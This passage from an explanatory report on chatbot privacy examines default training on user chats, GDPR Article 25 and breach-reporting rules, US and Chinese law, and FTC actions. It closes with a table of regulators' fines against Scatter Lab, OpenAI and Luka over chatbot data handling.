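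The third argument is that chats improve the product. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says conversations help make its models more accurate and safer. This benefits all users, including those who opt out. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data, but Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders can't see how companies do this.

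Product improvement is the weakest reason for training on private chats by default, because the companies already make exceptions. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree. By default, Google doesn't use recordings from Gemini's voice and video features to improve its services. When Microsoft began training on Copilot users' data in 2024, it left out people in the European Economic Area until further notice (*Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, 2024). Companies would probably collect much less training data if they had to ask everyone first, but these exceptions show that they can run their services without that data.

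### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring the safeguards in this section. Under Article 25, a company must by default use only the personal data it needs for each purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, how long it stores the data and who can access it. In particular, a company must not make personal data available to an unlimited number of people without the user's involvement. An open chat database seems to clearly break this rule. The case of a shared link is less clear, because the user pressed a button to share it.

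Article 25 lets companies consider cost and risk, and it doesn't require a particular technology or set a number of days. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether 18 months is longer than necessary for a chatbot.

The GDPR also requires a company to tell its regulator about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A host that processes chats for an app must tell the app's company, which then has to work out whom to warn. The deadline starts only when a company learns of the breach, so it does little for users when nobody has noticed the theft, as with the three hosts Dragos contacted.

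The United States has no general federal privacy law. Every state requires companies to report certain breaches, but many of these laws cover only listed kinds of data, such as social security numbers and bank details, so a company might not have to report a leaked chat about a marriage. In China, providers of AI services may not unlawfully keep or share records that can identify a user. Those rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they may not protect foreign customers of a company such as MiniMax.

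The main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to share chats with advertisers but its website shares them anyway, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive even if the company didn't mean to mislead anyone. In 2023, the FTC acted against GoodRx, a prescription-discount service, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for sharing users' health information with advertising companies despite their privacy promises. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and BetterHelp $7.8 million. The facts resemble what Bekos and colleagues found on several chatbot websites, though neither case involved a chatbot.

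In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for marketing materials, documents on privacy policies and records of security incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and recent safety incidents seem to have prompted the inquiry more than leaked chats did.

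### Penalties so far

Regulators have already fined several companies over chatbots:

| Date | Regulator | Company and product | Fine | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | South Korea | Scatter Lab, Lee Luda | 103.3 million won (about $93,000) | Built a chatbot from people's private messages without proper consent |
| July 2023 | South Korea | OpenAI, ChatGPT | 3.6 million won (about $2,800) | Reported a leak of 687 users' details too late |
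| December 2024 | Italy | OpenAI, ChatGPT | €15 million | Trained on personal data without a proper legal basis, failed to report a breach, lacked age checks |
| April 2025 | Italy | Luka, Replika | €5 million | Lacked a proper legal basis and age checks, gave users poor privacy information |

OpenAI challenged the Italian fine in court, so it may not have had to pay the amount the regulator set. Both fines against OpenAI involved a fault in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and some subscribers' payment details.

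None of these fines punished a developer for leaving a database of chats open. The Korean fine for late reporting was far too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size. The GDPR allows much larger penalties for breaking Article 25 or the rules on reporting breaches, up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Penalties of that size could worry a large model provider, but the maker of a small wrapper app may have no office in Europe and little money to pay a fine. For those apps, a check by the app store before release would probably protect more people than fines would.
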